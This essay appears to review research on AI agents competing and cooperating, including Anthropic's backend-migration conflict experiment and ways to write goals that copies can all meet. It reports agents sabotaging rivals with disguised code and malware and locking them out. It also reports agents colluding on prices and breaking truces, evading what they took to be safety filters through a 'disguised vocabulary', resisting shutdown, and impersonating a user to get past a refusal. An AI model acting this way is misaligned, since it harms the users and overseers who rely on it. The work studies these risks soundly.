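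It seems odd at first that agents told to outdo each other would fix prices together. If all the sellers keep to a higher price and share the customers equally, they all earn more but their ranking stays the same. An agent that cares about money gains from this deal and can gain even more by breaking it, but one that cares only about its rank gains nothing unless it benefits more than the others or breaks the deal.

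In a later test, models made deals and then broke them. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law but later proposed price floors anyway. TechFeed adds that Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, while both competitors undercut it.

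The models may have broken truces to finish first, or to make a profit. Andon Labs could test which by running the same market with and without the threat of shutdown.

### Cooperation when rivals can gain together

Yao, Chen and Zhang found in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) that copies could avoid most of the waste in Tullock's contest. In their version, an agent's share of the total bids determines its share of a resource rather than its chance of winning. All the agents ran Google's Gemini Pro in separate sessions.

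With two agents and a resource worth 2 to each, both bid 0.5 in equilibrium and net 0.5. When the prompt told agents to consider only the current round, they settled on these bids, as theory predicts. When it asked them to maximise their total over ten rounds, they gradually lowered their bids together. In one case, one agent bid 0.1 and the other 0.2. The first received only a third of the resource but still netted 0.57, more than in equilibrium, and it kept its bid low to encourage the other to follow. If both bid 0.1, each nets 0.9. For two copies and a prize of 100, the same change would cut each copy's effort from 25 to 5 and raise its net gain from 25 to 45.

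However, the agents got a lot of help from the ten-round prompt, which stated that lower bids would benefit everyone and advised them to signal with a low bid, match a low bid in return and punish a high one. Cooperation needed a strategy like this to last, because an agent facing a bid of 0.1 could net 1.21 in a single round by bidding about 0.35.

In a second game, two agents chose how much to produce, and the price each received fell as total output rose. They began at the equilibrium of 5 units each and reached 3.75 each, the best output for the pair, by the fifth round. When the experimenters made one agent produce more, the other retaliated, then returned to 3.75 once its opponent cut back. But near the end of the game, as its opponent ran out of chances to punish it, an agent began to cheat, raising its output to 4.5 in the ninth round and 5.25 in the tenth.

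Yao and colleagues conclude that models tend to cooperate when they have several rounds and the context is not zero-sum. But the models behaved erratically when they could see only the total of everyone's choices, and they went back to pursuing their own gain when one model valued the outcome much more than the other. The researchers did not run the same games with a prompt that called the games zero-sum, so they cannot say how much the description mattered.

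The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game were apparently all Claude models, and they matched each other's prices even when they could not communicate directly. When they had a private channel, they began to collude in the first round, with one agent writing that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Suppose four sellers pay 10 for an item and 100 customers want one each. If all four charge 14 and split the customers equally, each earns 100. A seller that charged 13.99 would win every customer and earn 399, if the others did not respond. The agents therefore had to give up an immediate gain to keep their prices up, and they did so without being told to cooperate.

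### Role, wording or awareness of a test?

Agents running on the same model fought in some cases but not in others. GPT-4o agents killed agents that were apparently their own copies, while Gemini Pro agents lowered their bids together.

| Study | Rivals | What the prompt asked for or threatened | Could the rivals gain together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Different models | One winner, removal for the loser | Not according to the prompt |
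| Zhou and colleagues | Same model, four characters | Survival of one's own family | Yes, by hunting together |
| Masumori and Ikegami, two-agent test | Apparently copies | No goal | Hardly |
| Andon Labs | Different models, including two Claude versions | Profit; in the Mythos Preview test, shutdown for the less profitable | Yes, by keeping prices up |
| Yao and colleagues | Copies | The agent's own payoff | Yes, by bidding or producing less |
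| Anthropic, pricing game | Apparently copies | The agent's own profit | Yes, by keeping prices up |

The rows differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a zero-sum description. Comparisons within studies are more informative, and two show that wording can change behaviour when the payoffs stay the same. Adding one sentence appeared to make GPT-4o less violent, and telling Gemini Pro to ignore future rounds was enough to produce the contest's equilibrium. But agents behaved much the same when Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or plain "attack".

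Role-play explains the most about the agents' behavior in Zhou and colleagues' simulation, where the prompt assigned them selfishness. It explains the least in the pricing game, where the agents had an ordinary business instruction and devised the collusion themselves. The Hunger Game Debate falls in between, because its prompt told agents that they were in a contest but did not tell them to boast or belittle anyone.

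A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real use. GPT-4o may have attacked less because it took the scene for a game. In a simulated market, suspecting a test could make a model more ruthless, since breaking a truce may look like good play when no real business suffers. TechFeed reports that Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs warns against taking comfort from this, because nobody has established that models can tell a simulation from real use as reliably as people can tell a video game from life. In Anthropic's automated audits, Mythos 5 speculated about being in a test about as much as Opus 4.8 did, and more than Mythos Preview.

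Neither Masumori and Ikegami's prompts nor those of Yao and colleagues mention that the other agent runs on the same model. This matters for copies because an agent that does not know it faces the same model has no basis for reasoning as Kimi did early in its training, when it kept its price because an identical model would do the same. Yao and colleagues did find that agents assumed their opponents' payoffs resembled their own, but that is a guess about what the opponent wants rather than how it thinks.

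Experimenters can give agents ordinary tasks that conflict instead of presenting them as competitors. Anthropic did this when it told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language.

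## What happens when working agents get tasks that cannot all succeed?

The program was a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. In each run, Anthropic started three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and put the backend on a fourth. One agent had to migrate the backend to the programming language Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Each run lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

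All three agents could write a new version, but only one version could replace the old one. Their goals were incompatible because their instructions conflicted, like those of the two users who want the same room at 19 and at 23 degrees. Nobody told the agents to win or described the situation as a contest, so any rivalry had to come from how they interpreted events.

### From interference to sabotage

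When they kept finding their work reversed, all the models Anthropic tested were quick to assume that the other agents were impeding them on purpose. They could instead have suspected a fault, an automatic process that restores the old version, or a colleague with a different assignment.

The agents then began protecting their own versions and sabotaging the others'. They cut off each other's server access, ran programs that repeatedly shut down rivals' work, and disguised harmful code as another agent's or as routine maintenance. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its Rust backend as the TypeScript one so that the TypeScript agent's guard program would leave it alone. Anthropic describes some of the code as self-replicating malware that became increasingly aggressive.

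Such a conflict escalates easily because each agent's defence of its own work looks like an attack to the others. A program that reinstalls the Rust version every minute protects the Rust agent's work but destroys the Go agent's. While all three agents keep reinstalling, none of them gets a working backend.

The agents also had administrator rights, so any of them could win quickly by locking the others out. In the running example, a copy that could do this without loss would get all 100, compared with 33.3 from a fair draw. It would get nothing if a rival locked it out first, so waiting is risky even for a copy that would prefer a draw.

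In its reasoning, a Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the other agents' access. It called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but wrote that the alternative might be an endless conflict that would make the server unusable.

Because the copies reasoned alike, they could have understood each other more easily. If a copy had asked what instruction would make it act as its rival did, the obvious answer was one like its own but naming a different language. The agents did not know that they faced copies, but an experienced engineer would probably make the same guess about a stranger. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a recurring failure to consider the goals of others. Researchers could tell the agents from the start that the others run on the same model, to test whether knowing this shortens the conflict.

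### How the runs ended

Anthropic classified the endings as force, passivity, truce or no settlement. It counts any solution that all the agents accept as a truce, so truces can affect the migrations in quite different ways.

| Ending | What the agents did | What this meant for the migrations |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent took away the others' access | One could go ahead |
| Passivity | All but one agent stopped taking part | One could go ahead |
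| Truce by standing down | All agreed to stop | None could go ahead until a person decided |
| Truce by tournament | All agreed on a way to pick a winner | The winner's could go ahead |
| Not settled | The conflict continued to the end | None was secure |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs (about 118 of 120), and Sonnet 5 had the next highest rate. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours, while dozens of runs with the two older models were still unresolved after four hours.

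A lockout can end a conflict faster than any negotiation, so a fast settlement is not always a good one. An agent that refuses to escalate behaves well, but if only one of the three keeps fighting, the least restrained copy gets the server, as a hawk does against a dove in the hawk-dove game.

To reach a truce, the agents first had to recognise that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They had no built-in way to talk to each other, so they left explanations and apologies in files and in the notes attached to code changes. In many of these runs, they also removed their harmful code and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," and admitted that it had behaved badly by running a disguised program.

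### Truces that began with a lockout

In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then gave the others their access back and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these runs as truces because of how they ended. It says the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively, and it warns that models better at carrying out tasks may also resort to force sooner.

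Giving the access back is a good sign about the agent's goals. A copy that cared only about winning would have had no reason to negotiate, because it had already won. The agent must have cared about something else, such as the other users' instructions or the rules of decent conduct among colleagues.

But the good result depended on the one agent that held all the power changing its mind, and the other two could do little to bring that about. If the run had ended an hour earlier, it might have counted as a settlement by force. An apology also cannot undo everything that happens during a lockout. On a company's real server, customers might lose service, or an agent might lose hours of work.

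The 98% therefore measures how often the conflict ended in agreement, not how often the agents avoided force. An operator would find the share of runs without any lockout at least as useful, and that share must be lower than 98% if even a few of the truces followed a lockout.

### Tournaments that suit the proposer

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament comparing how well the application performed in each language, and the winner kept the codebase. In Anthropic's example, the Rust agent proposed the tournament because it expected Rust to win. It looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but would probably favour its own version. In its reasoning, it called the plan "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up their migrations.

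A tournament, like a lottery, breaks the symmetry between copies without a fight, and it may also select the better program. But a copy with little chance of winning has less reason to agree to one. In the running example, with its prize of 100, each copy expects 13.3 from a fight. If the Rust agent wins the tournament with probability q and the other two have equal chances, each of those two can expect

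50(1 − q)

This is less than 13.3 when q is above 73%. A copy that cared only about its own migration should then prefer to fight.

The Go and TypeScript agents had the same training as the Rust agent, so they presumably knew just as well which language usually runs fastest. They could have insisted on a measure that favored them, such as ease of maintenance. After losing, they could have gone back to fighting, as a loser in the unenforced draw would. They did neither, which suggests they cared about ending the conflict or accepted performance as a good reason to choose a language.

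The tournament worked partly because the other two copies were less calculating than the Rust agent, which proposed it. If all three had pursued their own migrations as deliberately as the Rust agent did, they might have argued over what to measure for as long as they had fought over the server.

### Who decides which user loses?

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, objects that the tournament helped the agents agree at the users' expense. Two of the three users lost their migration in a deal the agents made among themselves.

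Two users were bound to be disappointed, however, because the three instructions excluded each other. The agents took away the users' decision about whose migration should go ahead. None of the instructions asked for the fastest language. A user might want Go because the company's engineers already know it, and all three users might have preferred to keep Python if anyone had told them about the clash. The agents left these possibilities open when they stood down and called for a human, but not when they held a tournament.

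Anthropic sees a wider difficulty in wanting agents to make important decisions without supervision, but also to stop and defer to a person when their instructions are ambiguous. An agent that can resolve a conflict by negotiating has less need to ask a person.

Willingness to concede can also be dangerous. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson asks how readily agents will abandon their own task for one that a group assigns. That readiness helped end the conflict over the backend, but OpenAI's agents also reasoned that they should continue a real cyberattack because their peers were doing it. Training agents to resist peer influence could tie them more closely to their assigned goals, which might make them slower to give way in conflicts like the one over the backend.

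### Copies with compatible tasks

Copies can also get in each other's way when they share an aim. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. In the runs with 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 requests to merge a change into the main program and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were merged. Many of the changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them.

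Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a large share of its changes while also doing real work on shared files. These are failures of coordination, and Anthropic describes no sabotage among the game builders. The theory would predict this of agents that share the goal of a successful game, but these agents also had a forum, which the three migrating agents lacked.

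Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 describes an accidental conflict between agents assigned to solve mathematics problems. A fault in the software that launched them sometimes put several agents in the same working directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could send to a service. Many of the agents shut down others sharing their resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some disguised their processes, launched decoys or set up programs to remove duplicates.

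These copies had compatible goals and conflicted only over resources. If one agent solved its problem, the others could still solve theirs, and even two agents with the same problem could both find the answer. Unlike the three migrating agents, they could all have succeeded if the launcher had given each its own directory and enough requests.

The agents had a reason to defend themselves even without a survival instinct, because an agent cannot finish a calculation after another agent has shut it down. The system card reports more generally that Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a goal set by a user. The fights fit this pattern better than they fit a dislike of other copies.

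The same model can also cooperate across separate runs. Anderson reports that in cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 instances coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Those agents could gain from what others had left behind, whereas each agent in the shared directory used up something the others needed.

Some of the mathematics agents also wrongly believed that safety filters were shutting them down for using certain words in their reasoning, when other agents were responsible. They responded by adopting what they called a "disguised vocabulary". This response is arguably more worrying than the fight, because the agents were trying to evade what they took to be a safeguard.

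### How rare are these fights?

Anthropic found the mathematics incident by running automated checks on most of its internal use of the model. Several kinds of misconduct, such as bypassing restrictions, appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored. Anthropic says fights between agents are even rarer and reports one instance, though it involved many agents.

Copies that share a workspace may fight often even if fights are rare across all tasks. Suppose one task in 100,000 puts copies in the same workspace, and half of those tasks lead to a fight. Only one task in 200,000 then leads to a fight, but an operator who lets copies share a workspace should expect a fight in half of those tasks. To estimate that risk, Anthropic would have to count how often its agents shared a workspace without fighting.

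The checks may also miss cases, so there may have been more fights than the one known. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic describes how it filters the alarms its monitors raise. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the filter reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discards most of the genuine ones. Researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice every problem, because its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and the company discovered this only when it searched its records after the incidents at OpenAI.

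The Risk Report is mainly about catastrophic harm. It analyses eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or escaping Anthropic's control, and none of them is a conflict between agents. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the change does not appear to be a response to the fight in the shared directory.

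In the September 2026 system card for version 5.1, Anthropic lists the misconduct that its internal monitoring found and includes no new case of agents shutting each other down. It does describe a conflict between agents that were not competing for anything. A subagent refused to post a code review because another agent's request did not amount to the user's consent. To get past the refusal, Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, started a second subagent and pretended to be the user. An automatic check blocked the command.

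The absence of new conflicts is only weak evidence that the problem has gone away. Anthropic says in the same card that its automated behavioural audit covers situations with several agents and very long tasks relatively thinly. The conflict over the backend involved both. Anderson finds that developers' system cards contain almost no tests of how agents behave together, apart from Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5.

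### Wikipedia's bots

Researchers had argued about fights between programs well before language models could do this kind of work. Volunteers run bots on Wikipedia that correct spelling, repair links and remove vandalism. In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues counted how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions during the site's first ten years. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot undid other bots' edits 105 times over that period, while the average human editor undid other humans' edits 3 times. The researchers interpreted many of the bots' reversals as conflict between bots whose designers had meant well.

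In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker repeated the analysis and reached a different conclusion. They used edit summaries and their knowledge of how Wikipedia operates to examine what the bots were doing when they undid each other's work. Most of the apparent fights were routine maintenance, some of it closer to collaboration.

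For example, suppose a page called A sends readers to page B. An editor renames B to C, so a bot changes A to point to C. Later, another editor changes the name back to B, and a second bot points A to B again. The second bot has exactly undone the first bot's edit. A researcher who only counts reversals will record this as a conflict, even though both bots did their job and neither obstructed the other.

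Geiger and Halfaker found some real conflicts, but these were a small part of the total. Their result shows that one program undoing another's work is not enough to infer a dispute. The agents in Anthropic's experiment made that inference about each other. An agent that installed its Go version over the Rust one was at first only doing its job, but the Rust agent took this for sabotage. Wikipedia's bots could not make that mistake because they were simple programs that did not interpret why a page had changed. They might repeat an edit for years without escalating.

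Some of the shutdowns among the mathematics agents may also have begun innocently, because an agent that finds a second process like its own may take it for a leftover from an earlier attempt and shut it down. The decoys and disguises are harder to explain this way. The agents' reasoning in the migration experiment, which Anthropic could read, is much better evidence of conflict than a count of overwritten files, because it shows the agents planning to deceive and obstruct each other.

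### What Anthropic's tests can show

Anthropic created the conditions for the migration conflict by giving the agents contradictory tasks and the power to lock each other out, without telling them about each other. *The Agents Called a Truce* treats the experiment as a stress test, because contradictory tasks and administrator rights rarely occur together in normal use. On this view, the experiment can show how a conflict develops but not how often one will start.

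The mathematics incident is some evidence that such fights can occur without researchers provoking them. Nobody intended those agents to compete, and their tasks did not contradict each other. Anthropic says that behaviour in real use inspired the migration experiment. The incident may have been part of that inspiration, since Anthropic uses the phrase "turf war" for both. But this was a single incident with a faulty launcher, so it cannot establish how agents behave in a system that works properly.

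In the migration experiment, the comparison between models is more reliable than any single percentage because all the models faced the same situation. The difference between Mythos 5 and the oldest models is unlikely to be due to chance. If Mythos 5 reached a truce in 118 of 120 runs, its underlying rate in this situation is probably between 94% and 99.5%. But all 120 runs used the same scenario, so they don't show how much the rate would change with a different task, a closer deadline or a user who insisted on the result.

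The agents' permissions probably matter a lot. Without administrator rights, they could still have overwritten each other's versions but not removed each other's accounts. The truces might then have come sooner, because no agent could win by force, or later, because no agent would have won decisively and regretted it. Anthropic could test this by changing one condition at a time. Giving the agents a shared channel or a user they could ask would be equally informative, since both are common in real workplaces.

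Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it tested its own models. It probably did not set out to make them look good, since it published unflattering findings, including sabotage by every model it tested. But its most recent models did best, and other researchers cannot easily check why because, according to the commentary, Anthropic released no formal paper, appendix or code with the experiment. It is therefore hard to tell whether Mythos 5 understands other agents better or has learned from training on similar situations that an apology is the expected ending.

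Each run used three agents running the same Claude model. This makes the experiment unusually relevant to copies, but it doesn't test mixed groups, where an agent that offers a truce could face a rival that never accepts one. Mythos 5 reached its 98% against opponents that were as ready to apologise as it was. A run with two Mythos 5 agents and one Opus 4.6 agent would show whether Mythos 5 stays restrained when a rival keeps fighting.

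## How can objectives be written so that every copy can succeed?

The three agents that fought over the Python backend did not set out to fight. Each had an ordinary instruction, but only one of the three instructions could be fulfilled. People who instruct several copies can often prevent such conflicts by changing what counts as success, while leaving most of the work the same.

### Rewriting the goal

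Suppose an operator tells each of three copies to be the one that solves a problem. A copy with a useful partial result has a reason to keep it to itself. If the operator instead tells each copy to make sure that the problem gets solved, that copy has a reason to share its result.

If copies share an impersonal goal, each may leave the work to the others. Suppose a solution is worth 100 to each of three copies, and any copy that does the work loses 20. In the symmetric equilibrium, each copy holds back 45% of the time, and there is a 9% chance that nobody does the work. With ten copies, that chance rises to 17%. The operator can avoid this by assigning the work to one copy.

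The agents in the migration needed a goal they could all share, such as getting the backend into whichever language its owner prefers. Removing the self-reference would not have helped, because "the backend runs in Rust" mentions no copy but still conflicts with "the backend runs in Go".

If a goal depends on rank, the operator can replace the rank with a threshold. Only one copy can write the fastest version, but all three can write versions that answer requests within 200 milliseconds. A copy that reaches the threshold gains nothing by slowing down the others. Suppose the operator splits the prize of 100 into three prizes of 33.3, one for each copy that meets a threshold requiring 10 units of effort. Each copy nets 23.3, and together they use 30 units of effort, compared with 66.7 in Tullock's contest. But if the threshold takes more than 33.3 units of effort to reach, all three do better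 by giving up, so the operator needs to know roughly how hard the task is.

A threshold that moves with the group works like a ranking, because three copies cannot all score above their own average. Group-relative scoring can therefore turn separate attempts into rivals. With a fixed pass mark of 50, three attempts that earn 60 points all pass, and none gains by lowering the others' scores to 30. However, a group in which every attempt passes provides no learning signal for group-relative training, so trainers who switch to pass marks must keep finding harder tasks.

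When instructions conflict, the operator can make each one conditional on the owner's choice. The Rust agent would be told to write its version and install it only if the owner chose Rust. If the owner chose Go, the Rust agent would still have done everything its instruction asked.

| Change | Instruction to the Rust agent | Can all three agents succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Migrate the backend to Rust | No |
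| Drop the self-reference | See that the backend runs in Rust, whoever does the work | No |
| Common goal | See that the backend runs in the language its owner prefers | Yes |
| Threshold | Write a Rust version that passes every test on your own machine | Yes |
| Condition | Install the Rust version only if the owner confirms Rust | Yes |

The conditional instruction needs a default, such as leaving the Python version running until the owner answers. It also needs an owner, so if three users have equal authority over the backend, somebody must first decide which of them chooses, or how they choose together.

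The agents could also compete over the owner's decision. An agent still trying to make Rust win could slant its advice, much as the Rust agent in Anthropic's experiment looked for measures that would favour Rust. The instruction should therefore define every choice by the owner as an equal success and require each agent to report the drawbacks of its own version.

All these changes assume that a copy's goal is the one its instruction describes. A copy whose goal is a high score will follow the new wording only if the scoring matches it.

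### Sharing the score

Trainers can give each copy a stake in the others' results. Suppose they score each copy on a fraction 1 − a of its own payoff plus a fraction a of the group's average payoff. When a is 0, each copy keeps its own result, and when a is 1, all the copies get the same score. In Tullock's contest for a prize V among n copies, a copy that spends x while the others together spend Y scores

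(1 − a) · [V · x/(x + Y) − x] + a · (V − x − Y)/n

The group's average depends only on total spending, because one of the copies always gets the prize. Setting the gain from one more unit of effort equal to its cost gives

(1 − a) · V · Y/(x + Y)² = (1 − a) + a/n

Identical copies spend the same amount, so Y is (n − 1)x, and

x = (n − 1)V/n² · n(1 − a)/(n(1 − a) + a)

The first factor is the usual equilibrium effort, and the second is the reduction from sharing. For three copies and a prize of 100:

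| Share pooled (a) | Each spends | Total loss | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 60 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 0.75 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 16.7 | 27.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |

Pooling half the score cuts effort by only a quarter. It halves what a copy gains by taking the prize from another, but it also shifts a third of the penalty for the copy's effort onto the others. With ten copies the reduction is smaller, from 9 to 8.2 for each copy.

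In the simpler game, where each copy either waits or spends 20 on a fight, all three copies still fight despite pooling if *a* is below two thirds. An agreement to wait is stable only when *a* is at least 0.875.

Trainers can reduce effort more with the same amount of sharing if they pool the prize but deduct each copy's effort only from its own score. Pooling a share a of the prize then reduces equilibrium effort to 1 − a times the usual amount, so pooling half cuts it to 11.1. But if the score ignores effort, a copy that cares only about its score will put in as much effort as it can for any a below 1, because it still scores higher by winning than by losing.

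Pooling only the results reduces a wasteful contest the most, but it also discourages useful work. Suppose a copy can use 20 units of effort to produce something worth 30 units to the team. If three copies pool the results but not the effort, its share is only 10, so it skips the work and free-rides on what the others produce. If they pool the effort too, its score rises by 3.3, a third of the net gain, and it does the work.

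Even with the right incentives, a learning algorithm may have difficulty identifying which copies contributed to a shared score. If seven copies' results vary independently and by similar amounts, their total varies 2.6 times as much as any one result, so trainers need about seven times as many episodes to detect the effect of one copy's action. A copy that did nothing also gets the same reward as the copies that did the work, so training may reinforce doing nothing, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

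### How much sharing is enough?

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculated how much of its reward an agent can keep before it prefers to defect. In one prisoner's dilemma they analysed, defecting earns a player 1 and cooperating gives the other player 3. If each player keeps three quarters of its reward and gives the rest to the other, defecting is worth 0.75 to a player, and so is cooperating, which returns a quarter of the other player's 3. If they share more than that, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

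If each player's help is spread evenly over all the others, players in larger groups have to share more of their rewards. Three players can keep at most 60%, and ten players only 25%. But if the players form a ring in which each can help only the next one, they can keep 75% regardless of the size of the group, if each shares only with the player that helps it. Trainers could apply this to copies that work in sequence by scoring each copy partly on the result of the copy that takes over its work.

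Sharing rewards equally doesn't give identical copies a way to decide which of them should act differently. In one of the games that Willis and colleagues describe, the group does best when exactly two of three players cooperate. Equal sharing makes all three such arrangements stable, but to choose among them the players need either a signal or a rule that singles out one player by sharing the rewards unequally. Similarly, three copies that pool a single prize no longer care who takes it, but they still need a way to choose which one will.

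Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how much sharing is needed in games too complex to solve on paper. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if some remain nearby. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which brings the cleaner no reward. The researchers first trained agents to be selfish, then gradually increased how much they shared.

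The agents in Commons Harvest recovered once each kept about 29% of its own reward and split the rest equally among the other six. Their total reward averaged 540, compared with 295 when they kept 33%. In Clean Up the threshold was about 25%, and one agent became a full-time cleaner that picked no apples and got its reward from the others' shared rewards. When the researchers started from agents that had only played alone, slightly less sharing also worked, though more slowly.

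In both games, agents that kept this much did better than agents that all received the same team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that a larger individual stake makes it easier for agents to learn which actions helped, and makes laziness less likely. In a third game, sharing slightly lowered the total reward because the agents' interests did not really conflict.

These thresholds do not apply to a contest for one prize. If seven copies in Tullock's contest shared as much as the agents in Commons Harvest, each would still make 60% of its usual effort. The agents also differed from copies because the researchers gave each one its own network so that they could learn different roles.

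### Guilt and envy

A different approach gives agents a dislike of unequal results. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from behavioural economics. An agent's score in a group of N is its own reward minus two penalties:

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The α term, like envy, grows when others do better than the agent, and the β term, like guilt, grows when the agent does better than others. The researchers used recent rewards rather than final totals so that the penalty came soon after the act that caused it. When they delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared.

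In an earlier version of the river-cleaning game, groups of five guilty agents collected many more apples than groups of ordinary agents, with two of the five consistently cleaning. Envy did not help, because fining an idle agent does not make cleaning more attractive.

In the apple-picking game, envy worked better. Agents could give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50, and one envious agent among five was enough to stop the others from stripping the field. But the fines consumed much of what the group gained. Guilty agents avoided this waste, but selfish agents could exploit them, so guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

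Envy would make a contest for a single prize worse. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α, the weight on envy, at 5. If three copies with that much envy competed for a prize of 100, losing would feel like a loss of 250, and the gap between winning and losing would be 350. In Tullock's contest, this would raise each copy's effort from 22.2 to 77.8. Guilt alone, at their best β of 0.05, would lower effort only from 22.2 to 21.1. Apples can be shared roughly equally among a group, but a single prize leaves one winner and two losers regardless of the copies' envy or guilt.

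### Contracts that change the reward

Agents can also agree in advance to transfer reward to each other depending on how they act. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposed a contract of this kind, which took effect only if all the others accepted. Unlike the contracts in the chip-giving game, which forced players to carry out an agreed action, these contracts left agents free to do anything.

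Suppose the three copies agree that any copy that fights for the prize pays 50, split between the other two. With a fight still taking 20 units of effort, their payoffs become:

| How many of the other two copies fight | Payoff from fighting | Payoff from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 33.3 |
| One | 5 | 25 |
| Both | 13.3 | 50 |

Waiting is now better in every row, so no copy fights or has to pay. The payment would also deter a copy that loses the draw from challenging the result.

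Christoffersen and colleagues proved that such contracts can always produce the highest total reward in equilibrium if one agent makes the proposal, the contracts can cover enough cases, and every agent can see what happens. Their experiments used two, four or eight agents in five games. In the river-cleaning game, a contract transferred reward to an agent for each piece of waste it removed. Ordinary training with contracts worked in the simple games but often failed in the complex ones, because agents settled on poor contracts before they had learned how to respond to good ones. The researchers then had the agents practise under random contracts before learning to propose any. After this, agents in the complex games nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents.

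However, the proposer can keep the whole gain. Without a contract, each of the three copies nets 13.3. A proposer could therefore demand nearly 20 from each of the others for signing, which would leave them with about 13.3 each and give the proposer about 73.3. Identical copies would then have a new prize to compete for, since the right to propose would be worth about 60. Letting several agents propose does not solve this, because the best total is then no longer guaranteed. An operator can avoid the problem by writing the contract for the copies.

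The researchers designed each contract by hand and left the agents one number to agree on. The game collected every payment automatically. An operator would need a reliable record of which copy fought.

### What developers tell their models

Developers can also write general rules for meeting other agents. In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions it should act on, from everyone else it deals with. An agent negotiating for a different person is not a principal, even if it is another instance of Claude. Claude should be courteous to such an agent if the agent is courteous too, but it does not have to follow the agent's instructions and may treat a clearly adversarial agent with suspicion.

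These rules would still let the three migrating agents work for different users but would limit what they could do to each other. The exception that permits suspicion is the weak point, because every model in Anthropic's experiment was quick to mistake ordinary work for deliberate obstruction. An agent that makes this mistake will think the exception applies.

Askell and colleagues also tell Claude to look for the deeper aim behind a request and to ask for clarification when the request is truly ambiguous. A user who asks for a Rust backend presumably wants one that works, and an endless fight over the server would prevent that. A Claude instance that directs others counts as their operator or user, so the subagents share a superior that can settle conflicts between them. The three migrating agents had no such superior. Anthropic expects to give more detailed guidance on systems with several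 agents.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command for prioritising and reconciling conflicting instructions. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, these instructions may come from OpenAI, developers or users, and a model that fills in missing details during a long task should carefully control its side effects in the real world.

A ranking like this works when one model receives both orders and their sources differ in authority. In the migration, each agent received only one order and the three users had equal standing, so ranking the sources would not have settled which order took priority. The rule about side effects is more useful there, since it gives an agent a reason not to lock out the other agents even when its own order is clear.

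### Choosing the best of several attempts

Sometimes an operator wants to keep only one copy's work, such as the shortest of three proofs of a theorem. This need not make the copies rivals, because the operator can ask each one to write a good proof and then choose among the proofs itself. A copy whose proof the operator discards has still done what it was asked to do.

Isolation keeps even competitive copies from harming each other. If no copy can see or change another's work or use up another's resources, a copy can win only by improving its own attempt or by impressing the judge. An operator should therefore check the proofs themselves rather than rely on the copies' descriptions of them.

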